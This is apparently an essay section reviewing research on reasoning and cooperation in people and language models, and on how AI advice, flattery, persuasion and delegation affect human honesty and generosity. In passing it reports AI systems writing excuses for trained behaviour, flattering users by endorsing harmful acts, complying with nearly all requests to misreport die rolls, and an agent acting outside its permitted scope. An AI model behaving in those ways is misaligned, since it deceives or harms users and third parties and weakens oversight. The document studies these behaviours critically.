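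*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses the same comparison in reverse, to explain people. It describes a participant in Kahan's experiment as writing out a chain of thoughts that begins with a political identity. When the numbers conflict with that identity, the participant concludes that the calculation must be flawed and looks for the flaw. On this account, more thinking makes the bias worse because each new step builds on the first. This illustrates how Kahan's result could arise but is not evidence that it does, and the failed replications count against this explanation too.

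In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll studied something closer to excuses for bad conduct. They used rewards to train language models to behave in certain ways, then gave them instructions that conflicted with this training. The models often kept to the trained behaviour and wrote plausible reasons why it was acceptable, while playing down the harm it could do. When other models read this reasoning, most of the strongest recognised the excuses, but smaller ones missed some of them and were occasionally persuaded. If the same holds for people's excuses, an AI adviser will need to reason at least about as well as its user to catch them.

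## Whether thinking longer makes people and AI models more cooperative

The language models that Howe and Carroll studied used their reasoning to excuse what they were going to do anyway. People may do the same when they hesitate over a generous offer. A few moments' thought may give them reasons to keep the money if their first impulse is to share, but it gives them time to hold back if their first impulse is to grab. Either could happen whatever a person's test score, since the effect depends on how long they think before a particular choice.

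### Giving first and calculating later

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that people tend to give on impulse and become greedier when they reflect. Across ten studies using economic games, people who decided faster gave more. This could be because generous people find the decision easier, so in some of the experiments the researchers hurried some participants and made others wait.

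In one experiment, groups of four played a public goods game in which each player had $4 and the experimenters doubled the pot. Some players had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to think for at least 10 seconds. Among those who kept to these limits, the hurried players contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money.

Rand calls his explanation the social heuristics hypothesis. In everyday life, people mostly deal with others they will meet again, so cooperating tends to benefit them and becomes a habit. People in a hurry follow the habit even with strangers in a laboratory, while those with time to think notice that nobody there can repay or punish them, and keep their money. If Rand is right, some generosity towards strangers is a mistake that thinking corrects. That would be a problem for Singer, who expected reasoning to make people less self-interested.

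### The players who answered too late

Researchers can force people to wait by hiding the button, but people told to hurry can still miss the deadline. In their 2012 comparison, Rand and his colleagues left out about half of the hurried players because those players took too long to answer.

Leaving slow players out of the hurried group can create a difference where none exists. Suppose hurrying has no effect. A third of people are naturally quick and contribute 70% of their money, and the rest are slow and contribute 55%. The hurried group and the waiting group then both contribute 60% on average. If the researchers drop the slow players from the hurried group only, its average rises to 70%, and hurrying seems to raise contributions by 10 percentage points.

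*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants, following a plan that Rand had helped to prepare. With everyone included, hurried players contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, which is practically no difference. When the researchers excluded players who had missed the time limits, the hurried players contributed 10.37 points more. The table shows how much more the hurried players contributed, in percentage points, under each way of counting. Its last row comes from a meta-analysis that Rand published in 2016.

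| | Everyone included | Only those who kept to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication in 21 laboratories | −0.4 | 10.4 |
| Time-pressure experiments in Rand's meta-analysis | 1.3 | 4.3 |

The replication did test time pressure, even though only 34% of the hurried players answered in time. If hurrying had raised contributions by 15 points among those players and had no effect on the rest, the average would have risen by about 5 points, but the margin of error rules out an increase much above 2. The late players also answered faster than they otherwise would have. In all but one laboratory, people told to hurry took about 12 to 15 seconds on average, and people told to wait took 22 to 34.

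Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, points out another weakness of time-pressure experiments. Players can spend as long as they like reading the instructions, so they may have decided before the clock starts. A ten-second limit also leaves time for some thinking. Researchers have tried to get faster decisions by letting people practise on other games first or charging them for every second they take.

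Isler, Gächter and colleagues largely solved the problem of late answers in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021). In their first experiment, 94% of the hurried players answered within 10 seconds, and they still contributed about as much as those who had to wait. In the second experiment, the limit was 5 seconds. Some players chose how much of their own money to add to a pot, while others started with a full pot and chose how much to take out, which is more like fishing in a shared lake.

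Time to think made no difference to how much players added to the pot on average. But those who could take from it left 5 to 6 percentage points more when they had to wait, so thinking seems to have helped some people restrain themselves. It may also have made a few people greedier. Among players who could only add money, 0.8% of those who were hurried added nothing, compared with 4.8% of those who had to wait. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the result about taking.

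### What the pooled evidence shows

Researchers have other ways of discouraging deliberation, such as making people memorise a string of digits while they decide. An updated meta-analysis of about 80 experiments, including the 21 replications, found that people contributed 2.2 percentage points more on average when researchers promoted quick or intuitive decisions. Most of this came from six experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, where the difference was about 15 points. Capraro notes that people may respond to such instructions by doing what they think an emotional person would do. Without those six experiments, the average difference was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. A single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to reliably detect a difference that small.

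Results from dictator games are similar. When researchers pooled 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants, promoting intuition had almost no effect on how much people gave.

Some researchers have found the opposite of Rand's result. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, people cooperated less when a second task took up some of their attention. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* reports that distracted cooperators were also less willing to punish partners who had cheated them. But distraction did not reduce spiteful punishment of people who had cooperated, or punishment of cheats by people who had cheated too. So people may need to think in order to enforce a fair rule at their own expense.

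Capraro's *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (2024), a later meta-analysis covering several kinds of decision, suggests that people's first impulses are mostly self-protective: to avoid being harmed, to avoid harming others (especially when they might get hurt too), and to avoid having less than others. These impulses are not especially generous or greedy. They might stop someone from starting a fight, but they would do little for the partner who gets $1 while the chooser gets $6, because the chooser isn't the one with less.

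On average, then, thinking for a little longer barely changes how generous people are. These experiments don't test Singer's argument very well, though, because the students spend the extra 15 seconds alone with a slider on a screen. They don't have to answer objections from neighbours they will go on living with, as Singer's hunter does.

### AI models with and without reasoning

Language models can also take longer over a decision, as reasoning models do when they write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared these models with ones that answer directly, to look for the pattern that Rand had claimed to find in people.

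Li and Shirado first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not normally reason at length, in a similar four-player game. The pot again doubled, but each player had to contribute all of its 100 points or none. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in only 33. Five or six steps produced most of the drop. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect, lowering cooperation by 58%.

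Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, each with one that reasoned and one that didn't, again with 100 trials per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200.

| | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
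| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model was less cooperative in every pair and every game, but the size of the difference varied widely. Google's Gemini went from nearly always cooperating to almost never, while Anthropic's Claude hardly changed outside the dictator game. The Claude comparison is one of the fairest because Li and Shirado used the same model and switched its thinking on, whereas OpenAI may have trained o1 differently from GPT-4o in ways unrelated to how long it reasons. But the experiment with 15 steps also used a single model and found a large effect. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated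 in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, although it gave away half its points in the dictator game.

The results on punishment are less consistent. In one game, a participant took 30 points from another, who lost 50, and the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart. But the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more in this game and less in another where the model itself was the victim. People in the distraction experiment punished cheats more when they could think freely. The opposite was true of o1, but not of reasoning models generally.

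### How free riders lose in the end

A model that considers only the present round has a good argument for keeping its points, since contributing leaves it 50 points worse off whatever the others do. But if all four players reason this way, each ends with 100 points instead of 200. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contributing can become the better choice if the others contribute only until someone fails to contribute. With these payoffs, that is true even for a selfish player whenever the chance of another round is above one in three.

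Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds, using every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups with four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points. This is apparently the whole group's gain from the pot, since constant cooperation would have produced a gain of 4,000. Groups with four o1 players cooperated about a fifth of the time and earned 740.

In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. The gap then narrowed, mostly because GPT-4o cooperated less, and cooperation fell below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less to the pot but still received a share. But the more o1 players a group had, the less the group earned overall.

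The more intelligent students at Warwick did better, cooperating when another round was likely and earning more as a result. The models had less information, because Li and Shirado told them only that future interactions were uncertain. Still, after each round they learned that they would play again with the same group, so by the fifth or sixth round they had some reason to expect another. A selfish player who reasoned well would have taken that into account, so o1 may simply not have reasoned far enough ahead.

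*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on whether additional reasoning helps. In its public goods game, seven AI agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. The agents could join an institution whose members rewarded and punished each other. A member could spend 1 token to make another member lose 3. The researchers tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They counted an agent as a free rider if it contributed no more than a quarter of its tokens.

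| | Average contribution | Average earnings per round | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |

The models without built-in reasoning again contributed more than the reasoning models. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, contrary to what Li and Shirado's results would suggest, though its earnings fell. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues calculate that agents would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone kept their tokens. At high effort, o3-mini earned less than 40. The likely reason is punishment. The agents gave out about one punishment for every five rewards at low effort, but almost as many punishments as rewards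 at high effort. The average contribution at high effort is also misleading, because about two-thirds of the agents contributed a lot and nearly a third hardly anything.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have changed their methods since, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

### Selfishness or a game to be won

These models may have kept their points because they misunderstood what the researchers wanted, not because reasoning made them greedy. Li and Shirado told each model that it was "participating in a game" and described the points it could earn, but they didn't explain what the points were good for or who the partner was. In the single-round games, there was no partner. A student who keeps $4 can buy lunch with it and knows that a real person will get less, but a model has no use for its points, so keeping them is poor evidence that it wants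 anything for itself.

Models are trained on a great deal of game theory, in which the standard answer to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. A model that treats the question as an exercise will give that answer, and more reasoning will help it reach it. In one of the trials with GPT-4o, the last of its five reasoning steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the instructions had not asked it to look after its own interests. Li and Shirado suggest a related but rather speculative explanation. Some reasoning techniques began as ways of beating experts at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and models may have inherited a habit of treating other players as opponents. Developers also train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and other problems with a correct answer, which could lead the models to look for a "correct" move.

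One test would be to keep the payoffs the same and change the story. The four players could be neighbours paying to repair a shared roof, with no mention of a game. If reasoning models then contributed as often as the other models, they had probably misread the original question. Li and Shirado cite earlier work in which models cooperated more when researchers told them to care about others, which at least shows that their answers depend a good deal on the instructions.

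Whether a model wants to win or has only assumed that winning is the aim may not matter much to people affected by its decisions. If a farm's AI system treats a water-sharing agreement as a game to be won, the neighbours' wells could run dry in either case. The models' behaviour is also roughly what one would expect if intelligence serves whatever aim a person or model already has, since the models seem to have assumed an aim and then reasoned towards it.

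### Generosity that costs nothing

In a 2026 study that seems at first to point the other way, researchers at the Perm campus of Russia's Higher School of Economics had ten language models from the United States, China and Russia play the dictator game. According to the Russian news site Rambler, the models gave away roughly 40 to 50% of the money, which is 41 to 68% more than people do. When players could take money from the other person, the models did so 29% less often than people.

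The models differed from each other here too. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and LLaMA behaved most like people, while Qwen and a model that Rambler calls GPT-4-mini were the most generous. Models tended to explain themselves with words such as "trust" and "fairness" when they gave more, and to write about rationality or getting the most for themselves when they gave less.

These results are compatible with Li and Shirado's, because the Perm researchers compared models with people, while Li and Shirado compared reasoning models with other models. Reasoning made models less generous, but even the least generous model in Li and Shirado's dictator game gave 28%, about as much as the average person in Engel's meta-study.

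Still, giving away points is easy when they are worth nothing to you. Petr Parshakov, who led the Perm project, says that models have no preferences or emotions of their own, and that we should speak of behaviour that looks altruistic. Even if he is too confident about what models lack, his caution about the game is reasonable. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and few people would object to an even split. A model may also recognise a famous experiment and repeat what it has read about fair behaviour.

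Decisions that matter in practice look very different from choices in games. An AI agent might spend hours on a task for a company and discover that it could finish sooner by using a customer's password. It would have to notice that this was wrong without anyone setting out an Option A and an Option B, and refusing might mean failing at the task. Li and Shirado cite research in which people's choices in games correlated with how helpful they were elsewhere, but Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found no such link in their own test. Even a reliable link in people would tell us little about models, which lack people's reasons for behaving consistently.

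Tests of what agents do while working on a task are therefore more informative than games played for points. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulation, a more capable model acted outside its permitted scope more often than a weaker one. The weaker model may have stayed within its limits partly because it lacked the skill to exceed them. If so, companies that rely on their agents' good behaviour may lose it when they upgrade to a more capable model.

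## How people behave when AI advises them or acts for them

How well an AI agent behaves depends partly on its user's instructions, and the user may have asked a chatbot for advice before giving them. Philosophers have designed artificial moral advisers to improve people's conduct, but ordinary chatbots may just as easily flatter their users or help them cheat. Some experiments test how people act after an AI system advises them. In others, people have a machine do the reporting or sharing for them.

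### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), Margarita Leib and colleagues tested the effect of advice with a dice game that rewards lying. The first player rolls a die in private and reports a number to the second, who then also rolls in private and reports a number. If the numbers match, each player gets 50 cents per spot. If they differ, neither gets anything. Two honest players match only one time in six and can expect about 29 cents each. If the first always claims a six and the second always claims to match it, they get $3 each. The researchers pay, so a first player who lies may feel she is doing her partner a favour.

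Before rolling, most first players read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. Some of the texts came from people, who could earn $3 if the reader did as they advised. Others came from a language model trained on the human texts. Only some of the readers knew whether a person or an AI had written their text. A comparison group got no advice.

In one study, players lied more after an AI encouraged them to, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest than players who got no advice. Telling players that the advice came from an AI did not reduce the lying. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), a later version of the study, concludes that people use AI advice to justify lying for profit.

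Perhaps advice to be honest failed because players learned nothing new from it. One AI-written text in the later version includes a warning that cheats might get caught and lose all their money. One human adviser admits that nobody can know what the player rolled, but trusts her anyway. A player who was going to lie already knew that she shouldn't. Advice to lie, by contrast, gave her someone else's approval, which is useful to anyone looking for a reason to believe what she already wants to believe. Another possible explanation is that honest players can't become more honest, so advice to be honest could work only on the players who were going to lie, and they may be the hardest to persuade.

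### Whether bad advice is an excuse

People who follow selfish advice may hope that others will blame the adviser. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested whether they do. People chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a carbon-offset charity got 40. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 recommending one of the options. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged the choices. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 to punish a chooser, who lost three points for every point spent.

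Evaluators spent 5.4 points on average to punish a selfish chooser who had received no advice. They spent 4.3 if the chooser had been advised to be selfish and 6.1 if the chooser had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment was the same whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although evaluators held selfish choosers more responsible when the adviser was an AI. The table shows roughly how many points a chooser would have left after average punishment.

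| Advice | After the selfish choice | After the generous choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 54 |
| To be selfish | 87 | 53 |
| To be generous | 82 | 55 |

Selfish advice therefore excused a selfish choice only slightly. Selfish choosers kept about five points more after selfish advice than after generous advice. The selfish choice earned far more points whatever the adviser recommended, so an egoist who expected this punishment would still have taken the 100 points.

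The choosers didn't pick their advisers, and evaluators saw only which option the adviser had recommended. Someone who consulted three chatbots and followed the only one that agreed with him would probably get less sympathy, though a chatbot that agrees may be easy to find.

### Advisers that take the user's side

In AI, sycophancy means a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is when people ask about their own conduct. The researchers gave 11 language models three sets of texts: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts by people a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as lying about when one sent some documents.

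In one of the Reddit posts, quoted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the possibly harmful acts. For the general requests, people endorsed the writer's conduct 39% of the time and the models did so 48% more, apparently in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The paper's main finding is that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure seems to be the average of the gaps in all three sets.

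The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues used only posts whose writers the community had condemned, so every mistake by a model counted as flattery. A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The general requests are better evidence of a bias towards the user, since people had endorsed some writers and not others. But even there, the percentages cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027.

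The tests took place between March and August 2025, and some of the models were already old. Newer ones may flatter less, or do it more subtly.

### What flattery does to an apology

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test whether such replies change people's behaviour. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit posts, in which the community had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or explained why it was wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI in eight rounds of live chat.

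Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves. The table shows how average ratings differed between participants with a flattering AI and those with a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
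|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how warm the reply sounded | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one. That is a large difference for a single reply, though it is easy to apologise to an imaginary person.

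The smaller effects in the live chats are probably a better guide to real life. People know much more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does, and most have already made up their minds about them. Participants' age, gender, personality and experience with AI made little difference to the effects, but nobody tested their intelligence.

One reason for the effect may be that flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. If Maria asked such a chatbot whether to admit that the $20,000 mistake was hers, it might tell her that she was under pressure and had her family to think of. That could all be true, but the reply would leave out Daniel, making it easier for her not to think about his written warning.

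The experiments had no neutral adviser for comparison, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The critical version may have made people more willing to apologise than they were before, and the flattering one may have changed little. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and say people often took replies intended to be neutral as approval.

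It is also unclear who was in the right in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, because the researchers asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and refusing to apologise for something you didn't do isn't selfish. An AI that told all of them they had behaved badly was no more honest than one that praised them all. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem if one accepts the Reddit community's verdict.

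### Why people prefer the flatterer

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value seeing themselves as good, and that flattery lets them do so without changing anything. Many participants didn't seem to notice the flattery and described the AI as "objective" or "fair".

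Knowing that the adviser was an AI didn't protect participants from its influence. In the second experiment, every reply came from an AI, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written theirs. Those who thought they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less and rated it lower, yet it influenced them just as much. In the dice game, too, players who knew that an AI had written the advice were no less likely to follow it.

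Competition between companies may not produce good moral advisers. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so if users even slightly prefer flattery, later models could become more flattering. Some customers would pay for a stricter adviser, as people pay for personal trainers, but those who most need to apologise may be the least likely to choose one.

### Persuading people to give

An AI can also talk people into behaving better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders. In the last experiment, they tried to raise money for the charity Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete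 facts about what donations achieve.

Participants texted with a canvasser or Claude for about 10 minutes, without being told which, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than a group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated, and those who talked to Claude gave 21p more than that group.

Six more people in every hundred gave something after talking to Claude, which explains part of the 15p difference between Claude and the canvassers. Donors also gave about 13p more on average after talking to Claude, so part of its effect was to encourage people who would have given anyway to give more.

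The canvassers were at a disadvantage because they had to type. In an earlier experiment about political opinions, the AI systems wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. They did not repeat that test with donations. A canvasser on the doorstep can also smile and show people a photograph, so the donation experiment doesn't show that Claude would beat one in person.

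### Whether the generosity lasts

A gift won by persuasion is prosocial in the sense used here and helps the charity just as much, whatever the motive, but it may not mean that the donor has become less selfish. Some participants may already have cared about children in poverty but doubted that 50p would make a difference. Facts about what small donations achieve could change their decision without changing what they cared about, as Hume's account allows. Others may have found it awkward to refuse after a friendly conversation. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven possible reasons for giving that the researchers asked about, from emotional appeals to useful facts, so the ratings can't show which reason mattered most.

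If the conversations had made people more generous, some of the effect should have remained. In September 2026, about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave. The difference between the two groups had fallen from 15p to about 1p, and the margin of error rules out a difference above 5p. The AI's effect on political opinions lasted a little better. It had shifted them by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points remained after a median of 10 months.

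A short-lived effect can still do lasting good if people make a commitment before it fades. An AI that persuaded someone to set up a monthly payment, as many of the Swedish donors apparently had, could benefit a charity for years. But people may be more careful with the money in their bank accounts than with a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues leave large and recurring donations to future research.

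Participants also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. An AI can therefore ask something of people without putting them off, a more encouraging result than those of the flattery experiments. But Claude was asking for 50p for a good cause, which is much easier than telling Maria that she behaved badly by letting a colleague take the blame.

The same skill would work for a worse cause. A swindler could use such an AI to raise money for an invented charity, unless its developers stopped him. In the experiments on political opinions, persuasiveness depended on how many factual claims a persuader made, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of that partner's claims were false.

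### Telling a machine to cheat without saying so

Someone who gets advice from an AI still has to tell any lie herself, but an AI agent can lie for her. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether people cheat more when a machine can do it for them. Participants rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each spot reported. An honest person could expect 35 cents, and someone who always claimed a six got 60.

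Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it. One group wrote rules specifying which number to report for each roll. A second group chose whether to train the machine on accurate reports, reports that were sometimes too high, or only sixes. A third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

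| Who reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reporting every roll correctly | about 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | Telling it to report every roll correctly | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choosing the accurate examples | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Setting the dial fully to accuracy | about 15% |

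Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that most people dislike thinking of themselves as cheats, and may give up 25 cents to avoid it. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that she is cheating, but if she turns a dial towards profit, she has only said what she would like to happen. She doesn't know exactly what the machine will report, and can tell herself that she never asked it to lie. She has the same kind of excuse as people who left the button unclicked in the wiggle-room experiment.

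The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who misunderstood the dial and picked a position at random had a 14% chance of being classed as honest. Some people may also have seen the second position as a harmless compromise. But the main result held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they labelled the ends of the dial differently.

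In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected more of them to delegate when they could give vague instructions, but about half did so with each method of instruction. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as in the first experiment. So people used the excuse that vague instructions gave them, but they did not seem to delegate in order to get it.

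Outside the laboratory, vague instructions are normal. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm that engaged in illegal price fixing, and whose sellers promised that it was "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". A landlord who wanted a higher rent would not have had to call his competitors and agree on one if he used such a program.

### Machines that do as they are told

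People often instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which can be precise or vague. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the dice task, both for a machine and for a human assistant. The writers said they had asked for some cheating in about 25% of the instructions, which is close to the result with explicit rules and much less than with the dial. Independent readers thought 40% of the instructions asked for it. Some writers may have hinted at cheating without counting it as a request, as one would expect if they wanted to be able to deny it.

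The people writing the instructions didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more often than they asked human assistants, but the machines complied more often. When told to claim a six every time, about half of the human assistants refused and reported honestly, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. In the working-paper version of the study, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%.

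AI could lead to more fraud even if it makes nobody more dishonest. A manager who wants false accounts has to find an accountant who will write them, and some will refuse or report him out of conscience. If AI serves its user's wishes, as Barnett expects, he could have it write them instead, so the same number of dishonest managers could produce more false accounts.

Developers can restore some honesty by adding messages about it to the model's instructions, as Köbis and colleagues tried. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity did less than a message that explicitly forbade the model to misreport die rolls, which worked best right after the user's instructions. But someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and forbid it. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded best to the messages, and the researchers suggest that developers had trained the newer ones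 more strongly to please users. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's models may refuse more often or less often.

Cheating at dice costs only the researchers money, and many people would consider that harmless. Köbis and colleagues describe another study, about tax evasion, as a conceptual replication of the dice study. In the tax study, cheating harms other people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on cooperation, predicts that dishonesty will increase as more people use AI agents, partly because developers design these systems to please their users.

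Delegating decisions to an AI doesn't make people behave worse in every respect. In the games reported in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants who could secretly let an AI decide for them did so 42% of the time, but this did not make the group worse off. People also treated partners who had chosen to delegate (0.53 on an index of prosocial behaviour) about as well as partners who had been randomly assigned to have an AI decide for them (0.55). An AI made the partner's decision in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether people are less kind when their partner's decisions are made by an AI rather than a person.

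### Machines that cooperate, obey or copy

If many people use AI agents, they will also meet other people's agents on the road and in the market. Regulators could require these agents to cooperate, in the hope that people would follow their example. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) tests this idea and two alternatives in computer simulations.

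The study used simulated players, not people. Each player was just a probability of contributing to a shared pot. Over thousands of generations, players that earned more left more copies of themselves, with small random changes. AI agents replaced some of the other players in each group.

In the first version, the agents always contributed. This made the pot bigger but did not make the players any more likely to contribute. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, players got back only 0.4 of each unit they contributed. That return is the same when the other three players are machines that always contribute, so a selfish player gains from the machines' contributions but still has no reason to make her own.

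In the second version, players controlled how often the agents around them contributed. Players soon had the agents contribute as much as possible, and kept everything themselves whenever that gave them a higher payoff. Contributing reduced an agent's payoff but not that of the player who controlled it. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver on a slip road who could program other people's self-driving cars to let her in, so that she gets onto the motorway sooner while the people in those cars wait.

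In the third version, agents copied the player's choice to contribute or keep her money. Suppose two of the other three members of her group are copying agents. When she contributes one unit, so do they, which adds three units to the pot. The experimenter multiplies these by 1.6 to get 4.8, and her quarter of that is 1.2. This is more than the unit she paid, so a selfish player should contribute. With only one copying agent, she would get back 0.8 and should still keep her money.

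In general, if a player has k partners, a fraction ρ of whom copy her, each unit she contributes brings a total of 1 + ρk units into the pot. If the pot is then multiplied by r and divided among k + 1 people, contributing pays when

r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1) > 1, or r > (k + 1)/(1 + ρk).

Hintze and Adami simulated groups of five, where k is 4. The formula gives these thresholds, and the simulations produced values close to them.

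| Share of partners who copy the player | Multiplier above which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| A quarter | 2.5 |
| Half | 1.67 |
| Three-quarters | 1.25 |
| All | 1 |

The calculation is sound, but the simulations are weak evidence of how people would react to such machines. Real participants often contribute something even when they would earn more by contributing nothing. Some people might feel ashamed to exploit a machine that always cooperates, particularly if it belonged to a neighbour, and others might exploit it more readily than they would a person. The simulated players could react in neither way, because only their earnings determined which of them survived.

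Copying is also harder outside a simulation. Hintze and Adami gave each agent the player's probability of contributing, but a real machine would have to predict what a person was about to do or go by what she did last time. It would then be playing a repeated game, in which cooperation can benefit players even without AI. And if most people started out selfish, machines that copied them would be selfish too, while machines that always contribute would still add to the shared pot.

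Even where copying works, it gives people a selfish reason to cooperate without making them care more about others. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) separates these effects in a related model, where moral AI doesn't change people's preferences during each interaction but does change what they can do and what they earn. Over time, the kinds of people who earn more become more common, so the number who care about acting morally could fall even if nobody changes their mind. The paper also cites earlier work comparing AI systems that cooperate with everyone with ones that cooperate only with people who do the same. Selfish drivers can take advantage of a self-driving car that gives way to everyone, but they have a reason to be considerate if it gives way only to considerate drivers, at least when the car can observe them.

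## Whether wealth and stronger machines weaken the wish for status

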